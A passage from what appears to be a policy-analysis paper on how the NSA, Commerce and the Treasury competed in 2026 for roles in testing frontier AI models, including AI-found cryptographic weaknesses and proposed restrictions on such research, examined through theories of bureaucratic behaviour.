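The June order assigned work to the NSA, but it does not show that the agency wanted the work. Better evidence came in August, when the agency's deputy director said that it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). That went further than both the order's framework, which was for models that cross a cyber threshold, and the White House's plans. The White House told developers that month that its voluntary testing program would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Nextgov/FCW, 2026, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*).

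An agency may seek a role in testing because it wants access to a model, rather than responsibility for the model's dangers. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, and a model that finds software flaws helps with both jobs. Himes described such models as tools for the agency as well as threats. The NSA also had reason to worry about losing access to them. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that some of the agency's staff could no longer use the model because of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. A formal role in testing could make the agency's access more secure.

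The NSA's reported moves on cryptography are a clearer attempt to control a risk. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that its researchers found with a version of Mythos. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use at the time.

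Companies then progressed faster than they had expected. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told both the NSA and the center at Commerce about this progress, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The companies had not broken the main forms of encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On December 2, the NSA and technology companies publicly warned that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than people had believed.

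According to two unnamed sources in a Reuters story, carried as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), all three companies had paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. VandeHei, by contrast, found it unclear whether all of them had. The Reuters sources also said that the agency was considering three restrictions:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances to do sensitive cryptography research.
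- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would see any significant code-breaking results first.

The public record supports only part of this account. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on December 5 that they were restricting what customers could do, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such research. The NSA did not comment. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has historically controlled exports of cryptographic technology, so formal rules could start another dispute between Commerce and the NSA.

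Under the proposed restrictions, the NSA could check who has a clearance and review results from a few American companies, but it could not stop researchers elsewhere from finding the same weaknesses. As the security expert Christopher Soghoian said, nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

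VandeHei also reports, without naming a source, that the NSA sometimes slows the release of new models, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". Executive Order 14409 would not give the agency the power to require such delays, so they would need either the companies' agreement or some other legal authority. After Commerce's sudden action against Anthropic in June, a company might find it hard to refuse an informal request.

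### Which theories explain the contest?

The NSA's mission explains its behavior well. Breaking codes and finding weaknesses in computer systems are close to what Halperin would call the agency's essence, and its strongest reported claims were in those areas. There is no comparable evidence that it wanted to take on AI's effects on biological weapons, or loss of control more generally. The joint guidance on control incidents that it published in October also concentrated on risks to computers and data.

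The dispute also resembles the quarrel over the U-2 flights before the Cuban missile crisis, in that each side already had people who could do a limited job. The NSA and the center had worked together since 2024 in TRAINS, a taskforce that the center chaired, so the question in 2026 was mainly who would lead. This fits Wilson's view that executives resist rivals for their agency's tasks. But people can disagree about who should lead without defending territory, and Commerce officials may have sincerely believed that companies would avoid an intelligence agency. If the Reuters account is right, companies later cooperated with the NSA on a very sensitive subject. That weakens the objection but does not refute it, because the companies had reason to fear what would happen if they refused.

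Niskanen's theory explains much less. The center's annual appropriation was only $10 million, and Executive Order 14409 gave the winners no new money. The NSA's budget is secret, so nobody outside government can rule out that its leaders hoped for more. There is no sign that the Treasury used the clearinghouse to seek a larger budget. Dunleavy's model explains slightly more, since the work brought the department's leaders close to the president on a prominent issue. But a clearinghouse also involves a lot of routine work on software patches, which senior officials would avoid according to his model.

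The NSA's leaders may have found the agency's role more acceptable because secrecy would make it harder to blame them for mistakes. The order has the agency's director decide what is covered, so the director could be blamed for missing a dangerous model. But the benchmark is classified, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the mistake was in the test, the threshold or the company's decision to release the model. This is speculation, as no official has given it as a reason.

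Bessent's own position explains why the Treasury was chosen over CISA better than any of these theories does. He was already talking to companies and had the president's trust. Sacks is even harder to explain with theories about agencies, because he had no agency to defend when he helped delay the order. Allison's bargaining model allows for people like them, and Krasner stressed that presidents choose whom to listen to. But no one could have used either idea to predict in March that a Treasury secretary and a former adviser would have more influence over AI testing than the head of the government's own testing center.
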